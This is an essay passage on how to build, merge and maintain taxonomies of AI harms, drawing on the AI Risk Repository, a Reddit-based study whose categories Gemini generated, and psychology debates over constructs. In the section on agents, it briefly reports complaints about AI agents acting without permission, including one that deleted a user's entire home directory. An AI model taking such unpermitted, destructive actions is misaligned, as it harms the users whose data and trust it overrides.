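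Researchers can separate a theory's structure from its applications by writing down what the three theories have in common, ideally as equations, and then listing the situations each specialized version is for. Self-control might apply to immediate temptations and grit to persistence over several semesters. This follows a "structuralist" view from the philosophy of science, in which a construct's meaning comes from its formal relations to other constructs and its intended uses, so disputes about its name matter less. Wortha and colleagues sketch such a network for self-regulation but don't write its equations.

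The AI Risk Repository lists "Overreliance and unsafe use" and "Loss of human agency and autonomy" as separate categories. *Move Fast and Mend Things* matches both to one category in its own taxonomy, "AI Addiction, Dependency, and Over-reliance".

Keeping only the category that outside coders apply most consistently might mean keeping the one about accepting AI answers without checking them. That would suit an auditor of office software but not a therapist whose patient can't stop talking to a chatbot. Organizing categories by problem would let the auditor and the therapist keep separate ones, and a regulator who wants people to be able to overrule automated decisions could keep a third.

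To apply the structuralist approach, one would start from what the categories share, which is that a person hands a task, a decision or an emotional need to an AI system. The harm from unchecked answers then has a simple form:

uncaught errors = tasks × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If an employee gives a model 200 tasks, the model gets 5% of them wrong, and the employee catches 60% of the errors, the employee will miss 200 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4 errors. This harm would disappear if the model made no errors. But a patient could be just as dependent on a chatbot that never made a mistake, and a citizen would still be unable to challenge an error-free model's decisions. These harms need different safeguards, so merging their categories would be a mistake.

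This approach seems the most informative of the three when someone can describe the mechanism that precisely. Nobody can yet write a credible equation for risks such as concentration of power, so organizing by problem is more realistic for them.

### A taxonomy from Reddit posts

The taxonomy in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, from October 2026, shows what expert lists can miss and what merging can remove. The researchers collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Google's language model Gemini selected 575,000 posts that seemed to describe AI harms and extracted 1.6 million short descriptions from them. It merged the descriptions in batches until 43,000 remained, then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

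Two researchers separately compared the result with the Repository's 24 subdomains. They agreed on 21 and settled the rest by discussion.

| Result | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 13 | Unfair discrimination, fraud, overreliance |
| Partly covered | 8 | Cyberattacks but not weapons, opaque platforms but not uninterpretable models |
| Not covered | 3 | Power centralization, environmental harm, AI welfare |

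Reddit users did write about the topics in the last row, but too rarely for any of them to get a category. The procedure dropped the 23,000 least common descriptions, more than half of the total, before it formed any categories. Even a severe harm could therefore disappear if few people mentioned it.

The team also lists four harms as missing from the Repository: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, use of people's data for training without consent, the burden of adopting AI at work too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. This overstates the gap. The Repository doesn't name the first three separately, but the team's own comparison matches them, at least loosely, with Repository subdomains. Training without consent, for instance, appears beside "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort".

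Grief is the clearest omission. It accounts for about 1.5% of the posts, and more than half of those are in three forums. Grief posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Psychological harm accounts for 14% of all posts, so only about one post in nine in a merged category would concern grief. Advance notice and downloadable chat histories could help grieving users but would do little for people addicted to a chatbot.

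Posts about AI agents show how a fixed list can become outdated. Complaints about agents that act without permission rose steeply in early 2026, after companies released tools that let models operate a user's computer. One user reported that an agent had deleted an entire home directory. Abercrombie and colleagues quote the UN's AI Advisory Board, which called trying to list all AI risks "for all time" a "fool's errand". That is a good argument against freezing a taxonomy, but not against shortening one, since a category can be added to a short list as easily as to a long one.

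The Reddit figures do not reliably show how common or serious each harm is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person posting. When the team checked 50 of the posts Gemini had selected, about 30% did not describe an AI harm. User frustration is the largest category, with 45% of posts.

### Who gets to name and merge categories?

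Abercrombie and colleagues argue that taxonomies reflect their creators' goals and biases, and that most serve practitioners and governments rather than the public. Their own working group was open to volunteers and decided by "rough consensus", a practice from internet engineering that lets a group proceed once it has dealt with the objections, even if some members still disagree. The group kept "personal health deterioration" and "damage to public health" separate, although the first can become the second when many people fall ill.

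An open call doesn't guarantee a representative group. Of the taxonomy's 16 named authors, 12 worked at European institutions. In the Reddit project, users supplied the descriptions, but Gemini merged and named them under instructions from a team of mostly Google researchers. The team acknowledges that labor economists or environmental scientists might have emphasized other harms, and that it can't tell how human researchers would have categorized the same posts.

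Health services have had similar disputes over standard questionnaires. *Mental health outcome measures in the Australian context* (2023) analyzes documents that call for such measures. It finds that the documents blame underperforming services and staff, and assume that a good outcome can be measured in numbers. *Uses and Abuses of Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs)* (2013) warns that standard questions can seem irrelevant to a patient and that clinicians can feel managers have imposed them. It adds that services still use them because comparison with national figures can help show how much a service improves its patients' health.

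Funders can impose standards too. In 2020, large funders of mental health research announced a plan to standardize measurement. Iliescu and colleagues object to the plan, but don't report whether it reduced validity in practice.

Bowling and colleagues suggest settling such disputes more fairly through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about whether a construct is redundant design and publish a study together. For AI risks, a taxonomy's maintainers could work with the people whose category they want to merge, such as users of AI companions. Both sides would agree in advance on which cases to examine and what result would justify the merger.

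### Living databases and versioned crosswalks

Supporters and critics of standardization both want open repositories. Iliescu and colleagues endorse the repository that Elson and colleagues proposed, but want a technical standard for describing the tests in it. An article published by SIOP proposes a wiki for tracking constructs. It argues that new constructs attract people because they tell new stories about current problems, even when older constructs cover much of the same content.

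A living database can make a merger reversible if it stores the narrow categories and combines them only in reports. Suppose it has 60 incidents of leaked data and 40 of surveillance. A report can combine these into 100 privacy incidents, but if the database stored only that total, no one could recover the two counts from it.

Updates to a taxonomy can also make its counts misleading. If the maintainers move surveillance out of "privacy", the privacy count falls from 100 to 60 although nothing has improved. A versioned crosswalk, which matches the categories in each release to those in the last, would show that the definition had changed, but not whether the change was fair to the people affected.

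Keeping a taxonomy up to date also takes a lot of work. Abercrombie and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on theirs and doubt that they can sustain the effort. Software makes revision cheaper. Computing for the final Reddit taxonomy, including sorting all the posts into it, cost about $127, and computing for the whole project cost about $3,500. But a model may draw the categories differently each time it runs, so a new category could come from a change in the prompt rather than a change in the world. People would still have to check each version before anyone used it to track trends.

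### When to keep two overlapping categories

Two overlapping categories should both stay if outside coders can find cases that belong to only one of them and at least one of these conditions holds:

- They need different safeguards, or different people are responsible for them.
- A merged total could hide what is happening to a smaller group.
- A law, a contract or a long series of records depends on one of the definitions.
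- One of the risks is new and the evidence is too thin to judge. In that case the maintainers should set a date to review it.

The definitions should mention the overlap, and a case that fits both categories should carry both labels but count only once in a total.

Grief over a discontinued AI companion and addiction to a chatbot meet the first two conditions. Personal and public health also qualify, because a doctor can treat one patient while a health authority has to protect a population. A taxonomy can merge "hallucination" and "confabulation" and keep "confabulation" as a search term, because both call for the same safeguards.
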